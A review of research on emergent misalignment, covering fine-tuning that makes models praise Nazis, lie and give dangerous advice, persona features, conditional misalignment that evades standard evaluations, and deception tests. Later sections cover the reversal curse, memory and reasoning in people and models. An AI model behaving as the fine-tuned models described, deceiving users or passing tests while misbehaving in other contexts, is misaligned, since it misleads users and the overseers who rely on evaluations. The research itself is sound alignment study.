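In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

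Researchers usually measure the effect by having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

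They also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, and the other learned from the same insecure answers, but with requests saying that the user wanted the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone does not explain the effect. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational version, gave misaligned answers when the test question also mentioned an educational purpose.

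### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on the code, while training on correct advice did not.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining. They then compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each one. This left ten features that increased misalignment in the original model when strengthened and reduced it in the fine-tuned models when weakened.

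The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The change in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those the researchers examined. The feature could also give an early warning, because it was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were harmful and the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

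Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona lowers the training loss on bad code or bad advice, but it also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely. The steering results are good evidence that persona features can produce and suppress misalignment, but weaker evidence that a single persona explains all of it. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour.

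Others have tried to use such directions to screen data before training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors", which researchers extract automatically from a written description of a trait. They can then flag a training example if the model's activity on it differs from usual along the trait's vector.

### One direction or several

A very small change can produce emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues induced it by training a rank-1 adapter, an addition to a single weight matrix W that leaves the original weights as they were. For an input x, the output Wx becomes

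Wx + (a · x)b

where training sets the vectors a and b. Whatever the input, the adapter can only push the output along the direction b. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

Nadaf used the same Qwen model to test whether the relevant directions exist before the harmful training. He had the untouched model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activity gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than random ones would. He then removed or added the directions:

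| Model and intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% |
| Same training, with the directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same training, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Never fine-tuned, with the directions added | up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions during training had a serious drawback, because the model also stopped learning to give the bad advice in its training data. The intervention may therefore have left the model unable to represent a reckless speaker at all, so that it had no such trait to carry into unrelated situations. Removing the directions only after training eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the finished model may also express it in other ways.

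Models trained on different data may also share components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They then ranked each model's attention heads by how far they pushed activity towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. When the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports and from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets consisted of bad advice.

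*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In one model, the directions from medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medically trained model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from it raised them to 15.28%. One direction can account for much of the effect in a given model, but different kinds of harmful training do not all seem to share the same one.

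### How far the effect spreads, and in which models

The most systematic comparison so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate was r before training and r′ afterwards, its score was

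(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B through 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

Part of Ministral's extreme score may reflect damage to the model, which also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B, at the other extreme, may have shown no effect because its unusual architecture let their adapters reach the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, the null result would be weak evidence about whether the model resists other forms of training. They also trained each combination only once.

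Whether a test detects a change in behaviour also depends on the questions it uses. After training on the insecure-code data, the eight models had an average rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but the broader test found an increase in discrimination.

Dubiński and colleagues found a worrying case in which models pass the usual tests for misalignment but give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles their training data. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when the prompt told the model to put its answer in a Python template, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model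 gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

These results cast doubt on a finding by Wang and colleagues, who nearly eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment with 35 small updates on secure code or correct health advice. Dubiński and colleagues trained their models on up to 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code, and some models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled code. In Rao and colleagues' experiments with financial advice, the model seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and to resist a second round of bad ones, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

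How far the behaviour spreads also depends on how similar a new situation is to the training data. Li and colleagues recorded the original model's activity on 822 test prompts and measured its distance from the average for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after training. The correlation between distance and harmful answers averaged −0.73 at the best layer. Changing the form of the examples but not their content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as Python code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

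### Training on hypothetical reflections

Good conduct can spread in a similar way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with concepts it is ready to put into words, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method called counterfactual reflection training.

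1. They had the model start 10,000 tasks and stopped each one at a random point.
2. They added a question that asked for reflection, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write an answer with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the answer, without training it on any of the actions in the task.

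Neither test prompted the model to reflect. In one, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user, and the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

After training, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space, the part of the model's activity that disposes it to say particular words. The researchers removed the vectors for these words to find out whether the improvement depended on them:

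| Test | Original model | Original, vectors removed | Trained model | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, the removal undid nearly all of the improvement and did not affect the original model. In the second, it made both models more deceptive, but the trained model kept most of its advantage. The researchers think the remaining gain may depend on other concepts in the J-space or on changes that their method cannot detect. The training was also more similar to the test than in the insecure-code experiments, since some of the reflections were about dishonest conduct in programming tasks.

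### Rival explanations

Two compatible explanations are that harmful training strengthens a shared trait and that training favours the simplest change that fits the data. In the made-up example, s is the trait, and training relies on it because this takes smaller changes. Raising the code tendency through p alone would take a change of 1, whereas using s takes changes of 0.3 and 0.1. In a real model, a rule such as "give harmful answers" may likewise be simpler than "give harmful answers only about code".

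*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. The paper's own experiments varied how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly less misaligned elsewhere, though varying the schedule is only one way to look for a narrower solution. The mixed-data experiments also fit this account. When the data include harmless conversations, a rule of always being harmful no longer fits them, and the model learns a rule that depends on context.

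Li and colleagues argue against the idea of a general evil persona. Misalignment from training on insecure code declined with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75, while misalignment from a prompt telling the model to be evil had an average correlation of −0.08. But the second average includes a correlation of −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another. A model could also learn a persona that is active only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results.

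A third account is that the model treats its training data as evidence about who is writing. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is probably malicious in other ways, whereas someone who supplies the same code for a class is not. This explains the educational control better than the other accounts do on their own. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) found that identical code gave different and often opposing gradients, depending on the kind of request that came before it. The account also predicts that harmless traits should spread. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to answer with archaic bird names and took on a broad 19th-century persona, which a feature for harmfulness could not explain. However, the effect was much weaker in an open model and not significant in Qwen3-8B.

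Evidence from smaller models on the original effect is also mixed. Nadaf found that the first update on insecure code pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first update on the educational version did. But after 375 updates, the models trained on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

Giordani himself prefers a different explanation: that harmful training wears away the model's earlier safety training and exposes the behaviour underneath. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this is not the full explanation. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It was not broadly misaligned at first, but training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

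Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another. A fair test would use the same model for every comparison. Researchers could keep the answers fixed and change only the apparent author, including the author's harmless traits. They could make a narrow rule easier to learn without changing the author, and measure whether the trained behaviour spreads less. They could also block a suspected trait feature during training, but the result would be informative only if the model still learned the narrow task, and Nadaf's model did not.

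Nadaf tried one test of the author account. If that account is correct, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount of bad advice on one. Spreading the data over four subjects made misaligned answers more probable than he expected from combining four separately trained models, but the result reversed when he also counted changes in the probability of good answers. In the answers the model wrote, training on four subjects was not reliably worse than training on one.

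## How models and people store and recall facts

The two-hop tests counted a fact as known if the model could answer a direct question about it. This is a weak test, because a model that answers one question about a fact may fail when the question is reversed. Performance also depends on whether the model has to recall the fact from its weights or can read it in the text it is processing.

### Weights, context and human memory

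Training stores facts in a model's weights, where they stay until someone trains the model again. Attention can also retrieve information immediately from the model's context, the text it is currently processing, without changing the weights. The model loses that information once the text leaves the context.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of human memory. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the capital of France, while episodic memory holds particular experiences, such as a conversation at breakfast. Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is using right now, such as a phone number they are about to dial. A model's weights are somewhat like semantic memory, and its context is somewhat like working memory. A plain language model has nothing that closely matches episodic memory, because it cannot reread the documents it was trained on.

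According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain needs both a fast and a slow learning system. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual episodes. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and learns what many experiences have in common. Rapid changes in the neocortex could damage older knowledge, so the hippocampus keeps new episodes separate and replays them over time, which lets the neocortex absorb them gradually. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, suggest that the fast system also lets a person later use a stored episode for a purpose they did not have in mind at the time.

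### The reversal curse

In 2023, language models turned out to depend heavily on the order in which they had read a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. In one set of facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. A third set appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts are reversible. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new questions:

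| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description, the model was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one from the training set. Neither larger models nor more data helped. The models could not reverse facts stored in their weights, but when the prompt contained the fact, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it at least 96% of the time.

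Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information, but Llama-1 models without such training had a similar gap.

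A possible explanation, the researchers suggested, is that training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A. Making A more likely after B might be useful later, but it does not lower the loss on that sentence.

### Causes and remedies

If this explanation is right, models that learn by filling in gaps should do better, since they sometimes have to predict the start of a sentence from its end. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model of this kind, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversal. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the models it studied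 had learned which relations are inverses of each other. Their errors came from word order, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

A model that passes a reversal test may still not store the fact as a single unit. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on facts with some of the words hidden. When tested on facts about invented celebrities, a BERT model correctly reversed 86.4% and a Gemma model 45.0%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name and so did not train the models to predict it from the description. Even in the successful models, a fact and its reverse produced very different activity. In Gemma, a linear probe could not distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between unrelated facts. These results suggest that the models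 stored the two directions separately, though they do not rule out a nonlinear link between them.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a remedy that needs no reversed facts. They added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A simplified example with one couple shows why this could work. Suppose a matrix holds the strength of each link from the person in the question to the person in the answer:

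| | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Alice" | p | x |
| Answer "Bob" | f | q |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes f large, say 1. To answer "Who is Bob's wife?", the model needs x to be above zero. Of all the matrices that fit the data, gradient descent in this kind of model tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that for a two-by-two matrix equals

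√(p² + q² + f² + x² + 2|pq − fx|)

If the training data contain only the forward fact, p and q can be zero. The norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. The added sentences force p and q up to about 1. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, when x = 0, but 2 when x = 1. The matrix with the smallest norm therefore includes the reverse link, although that link does not appear in any training sentence.

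The proof applies to a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, and it assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite vectors. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, the added sentences raised success on reversal from almost zero to 50%. This seems to conflict with the finding that models must be trained to predict the name from the rest of the fact, but the two papers used different models and data.

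Diffusion language models, a newer design that fills in hidden words in any order, still had some reversal failures in analyses cited by *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). However, a model should not reverse every sentence it reads, since a canary is a bird but not every bird is a canary. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), a test that simply swaps A and B in "A is B" may count a mistake as correct.

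### Forward and backward recall in people

Psychologists have studied the same question with pairs of unrelated words. A participant studies "lemon–ladder", for instance, and later has to recall "ladder" from "lemon" or "lemon" from "ladder". Kahana (2002), in *Associative symmetry and memory theory*, describes a mathematical model in which studying a pair adds two links to a memory matrix W:

W(new) = W(old) + γ_f b aᵀ + γ_b a bᵀ

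Here a and b are the vectors for the two words, and γ_f and γ_b are the strengths of the forward and backward links. Multiplying W by a retrieves an approximation of b, and multiplying it by b retrieves an approximation of a. If γ_b is zero, only forward recall works, as in the reversal curse. If the two strengths are always equal, the pair behaves like a single unit that either word can retrieve.

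Most of the experiments that Kahana reviewed found that people recalled such pairs about equally well in both directions. But two independent links of equal average strength could produce the same averages, so Kahana tested each pair twice. The correlation between forward and backward recall of the same pair was close to 1, and so was the correlation between two tests in the same direction. This favours the idea that each pair is stored as a single unit, although Aenugu and Huber caution that differences between people and between word pairs can make recall look symmetric. For example, someone with a good memory will tend to do well on both tests.

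Another objection is that participants may get unintended backward practice or see both items at the same time. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, removed explicit backward training in one experiment and separated the items by a one-second delay in another. People still learned the associations in both directions.

Recall is less symmetric for longer sequences. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of serial lists*, found that forward recall was better for lists and even for groups of three words. When people can recall a list in any order, they are about twice as likely to follow a word with the one after it on the list as with the one before it. In an experiment by Nancy Waugh that Kahana describes, people became faster at recalling pairs forwards after long practice, then slowed almost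 to their original speed when the direction changed.

Some associations in general knowledge are much stronger in one direction than the other. *CLAD*, a paper about a database of Chinese word associations, cites English data in which 69% of people responded to "canary" with "bird", but only 6% responded to "bird" with "canary". The task asks for the first word that comes to mind, and there are many other birds, so the other 94% may still have been able to recall "canary" when given "bird".

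Berglund and colleagues knew of no effect in people as stark as the one in models, which scored near zero on reversed facts. The comparison is not quite fair, because people in most of these experiments were recalling word pairs they had recently studied, while the models had to rely on their weights. A model with the pair in its context would be a closer match, and such models reverse facts almost perfectly.

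### Latent learning

In early twentieth-century experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water in them. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water. Psychologists call this latent learning, which means picking up information that has no immediate use but may be useful later.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability when they learn through their weights, and that the reversal curse is one example. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" teaches a model to get from Plato to Aristotle. The sentence also answers "Who taught Aristotle?", but nothing in the training makes the model store that answer in a usable form. They give the same explanation for the failure to combine two separately learned facts.

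They tested the idea with 4,096 invented codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into other symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's translations, and others used them to encode messages. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the list but never in a message. After training, a transformer could recite these codebooks, and it could use the missing symbols when the list was in its context. Without the list, it almost always failed to encode messages made up of those symbols.

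The researchers then added the relevant training document to the context, along with several irrelevant ones. This largely solved the codebook test and a reversal test, while irrelevant documents alone hardly helped. It worked well only if the model had also learned from its training documents to use information from earlier in the same document. Without that training, accuracy was only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks.

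Retrieval helped less in a simulated maze. During training, the program had often passed certain objects but never had to go to them. Retrieved episodes made it better at finding these objects, though still much worse than at finding its usual goals. In another test, models did fairly well without retrieval when related facts strongly suggested the answer, for example when every other bird in the data had wings.

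These experiments show what a model can do when researchers supply the right episode, but a person has to find the memory unaided and often cannot. The evidence for a link with the hippocampus is also mixed, because damage to it and nearby regions impaired latent learning in some animal and human experiments but not in others.

### Facts that models store but do not recall

A model can also have a fact in its weights and fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four differently worded questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

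GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The problem was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and could recall 84.6% of those. It had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth but could recall only 63.3% of those.

Reversal still caused some difficulty, though far less than in 2023. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have associations in both directions and merely fail to recall the reverse one. A simpler explanation is that the answer options let the model use the forward association. For example, if the question is which band played its first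 gig at the Boardwalk club, and "Oasis" is among the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether it was the Boardwalk.

Written reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2, even though the questions needed only one step. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with such questions, using models whose reasoning they could turn on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets of questions, in some cases nearly doubling it, so it helped the models reach correct answers that they had rarely found in repeated attempts without it.

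Extra computation explains part of the gain. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length as the original reasoning. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less. More repetitions stopped helping after about 2,000 tokens on the first set, and never helped as much as real reasoning.

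The other part comes from what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it first gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly after seeing a list of the first nine. The researchers call this factual priming and compare it with how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people. In this example, however, the list also rules out nine wrong answers, so the model might be using elimination as well.

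False facts that a model recalls for itself can also lead it to a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the intermediate facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions could cause both false recall and wrong answers, but a difference remained between attempts at the same question.

Calderon and colleagues compare the benefit of reasoning with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure they know a word but cannot produce it until they think about related things. They do not suggest the underlying processes are the same.

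### Recall within the current text

Models are clearly better than people at recalling text they have just been given. Attention can retrieve an exact word from thousands of tokens earlier, and even Allen-Zhu's small transformers almost never missed a birth year that the prompt stated directly. Most adults can repeat only about seven random digits after hearing them once, and they soon forget them if distracted. However, a model does not necessarily have all the available text ready for use. Claude's J-space, for example, held only a few words of an unrelated list at a time.

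People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. The language models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied had a similar weakness in the middle of lists. The models still had access to every word, so their errors came from failing to find the right item rather than forgetting it.

The closest comparison of mechanisms is *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024), which compares induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a mathematical account of how people recall lists. In that account, each word becomes linked to a mental context that changes gradually as the person studies the list. Recalling a word partly restores its context, which brings back nearby words in the list, especially the next one. *Free recall of semantically related words reveals similarity structure* reviews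 evidence that people do tend to recall together words that they studied close together.

An ideal induction head always copies the next token, whereas people recalling words sometimes skip some or go backwards. Li and colleagues found attention heads with human-like biases in the middle and late layers of large language models. Removing these heads suggested that they contribute to learning from the context. The heads resemble a theory of human recall, which is only indirect evidence about how the brain recalls things.

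Working memory also involves changing what one remembers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, tested this in 26 models that accept audio. The model hears a conversation in which speakers add, remove, replace and move items on a list, and must then report the final list. The models averaged 55% across this and five other memory tasks, but their scores differed greatly. On the whole benchmark, which also covers hearing, reasoning, knowledge and efficiency, six models scored higher than the human participants. The human scores are rough because only two to five people answered each question. A model could also get the final list wrong because it misheard an item, and hearing was the area where every model did worse than people.

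## People and models given the same reasoning problems

When people and models attempt the same problems, researchers can compare how many answers each gets right, which mistakes each makes, and how each reaches an answer. A person and a model with the same score can fail on different problems, and even when they make the same mistakes, they can make them for different reasons. Most studies compare only scores and mistakes, because researchers can rarely alter a person's internal activity as they can a model's.

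People and models also need to be tested under the same conditions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a case in which they were not. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", not "keys". Lakretz and colleagues reported that transformers did worse than chance on such sentences, while people generally do better. But only the people had received instructions. When Lampinen showed a model with 7 billion parameters two example sentences before testing it, it did at least as well as people.

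### New commands made of familiar words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge into a test called SCAN. A network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. SCAN has 20,910 commands, built from 13 words. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one word at a time.

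After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. The networks did much worse when Lake and Baroni held out particular kinds of command. In one test, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, but included every use of "walk", "run" and "look". The best network then carried out only 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words. In another test, the networks trained on commands that need up to 22 actions, and the best one got 20.8% of the longer commands right.

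When "turn left" was the command trained only on its own, the best score was 90.3%. Turning left also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen how it combines with other actions, whereas jumping occurred only in the answer to "jump". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had already suggested that the data might give a network too little reason to treat jumping like walking. However, adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on the rest to only 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

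Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find the "jump" test easy, but they had not tested anyone. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they taught 25 people an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. The participants saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new questions. They got 80.7% right. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave exactly one circle for each word.

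The researchers compared the people tested with a transformer of 1.4 million parameters, the kind of network whose circuit Tang and colleagues later worked out. They trained it on 100,000 small problem sets, each with its own invented grammar, so that it practised working out meanings from examples. The training sets did not include the grammar used to test people. The most systematic of ten trained networks averaged 82.4% when the researchers sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned them, and 100% when they always took its most likely answer.

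The network's accuracy closely matched people's, but the researchers had partly built in the similarity in errors. During training, they replaced some correct answers with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people make them. A version trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. A program that applied explicit symbolic rules, with the same human biases added, predicted those responses about as well as the original network did. People's answers on this test therefore fit two very different mechanisms about equally well.

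The same kind of training reduced the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% for an ordinary transformer to 0.22%. The original failure therefore resulted from how researchers had trained the networks, not from a general limit of neural networks. On longer action sequences, however, the network still got everything wrong.

Critics doubt that the network is as systematic as people are. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it had trouble with rules even slightly different from those in its training, and that it was inconsistent on many problems that resembled its training. All its training grammars had exactly four colour words and three operations, and no operation could produce more than eight circles, so "repeat nine times" was outside its training. The human participants had no such training.

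*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also reports failures and explains why they matter to the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have compositional abilities, so one successful network would not refute them, but a training method that reliably produced such abilities would. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method does not extend to kinds of problem that were absent from training. Their preliminary tests suggested that GPT-4 might still perform poorly on such tasks, but that model dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current ones.

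### Everyday cause and effect

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on 433 short stories that require only everyday knowledge. Each story has a blank and two ways to fill it. One reads: "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ..." The options are "warmer" and "colder". The right answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". When the story said that the soup got colder and asked where it was, people usually answered correctly that it was on the table.

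People were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both significantly better than people. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched the human pattern, scored only 61%. The researchers divided the stories into 22 groups, by subject and by whether the question asked for a cause or an outcome. Across these groups, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the strength of Gemma's preference for the right answer. The strongest models were less like people because they avoided many of the mistakes people made, so the shared errors are more typical of smaller models than of the best current ones.

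Changes that should not matter had large effects. When coffee replaced soup on the table, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when stew replaced it. Gemma's accuracy also varied with such details, and this variation correlated moderately (0.40) with people's. When a second group of participants were shown the questions they had missed a second time, they tended to repeat their errors and gave reasons for them, so guessing does not fully explain the errors.

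Some of these answers may be sensible readings of an odd story. People usually heat stew on a stove, and a storyteller who mentions a stove usually has a reason. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the stories are somewhat ambiguous, so they asked only which of two options was more likely.

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues tested 313 speakers of four languages and 25 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for this habit of reading more into a sentence than it strictly says. In one item, someone promises that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn. The lawn is not mown, and the question is whether he got the money. Neither answer follows logically, since he might have got it for something else, but people tend to take "if" as "only if" and answer no.

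Some models followed strict logic and ignored the implied meaning, while others applied one interpretation to every kind of "if" sentence. The scoring counted only the implied answer as correct, so a model lost marks for answering that one cannot tell. In the soup story, the literal reading is scored as correct. The human habit of inferring implied meaning can therefore raise a person's score on one test and lower it on the other.

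### From attention heads to human minds

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of the human-like answers inside the models. They describe the parts they studied as neurons, but these were attention heads. For each story, they measured the model's preference for the right answer:

D = score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer

They then made two kinds of change to the story. One kind altered the right answer, for example by changing "The painting is North of Ali" to "The painting is South of Ali". The other altered only irrelevant content, for example by changing the painting to a mountain. They copied one head's activity from the changed story into the original and calculated

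Δ = D(original) − D(with the copied activity)

A head counts as content-sensitive if its average Δ is higher for changes in content, and as abstract if it is higher for changes that alter the answer.

When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B, the correlation between its answers and people's fell quickly. Switching off the most abstract heads had less effect than switching off random ones. The researchers found the same order of effects across 15 models and concluded that the models answer like people because they match patterns, and that everyday human reasoning probably relies heavily on pattern matching too.

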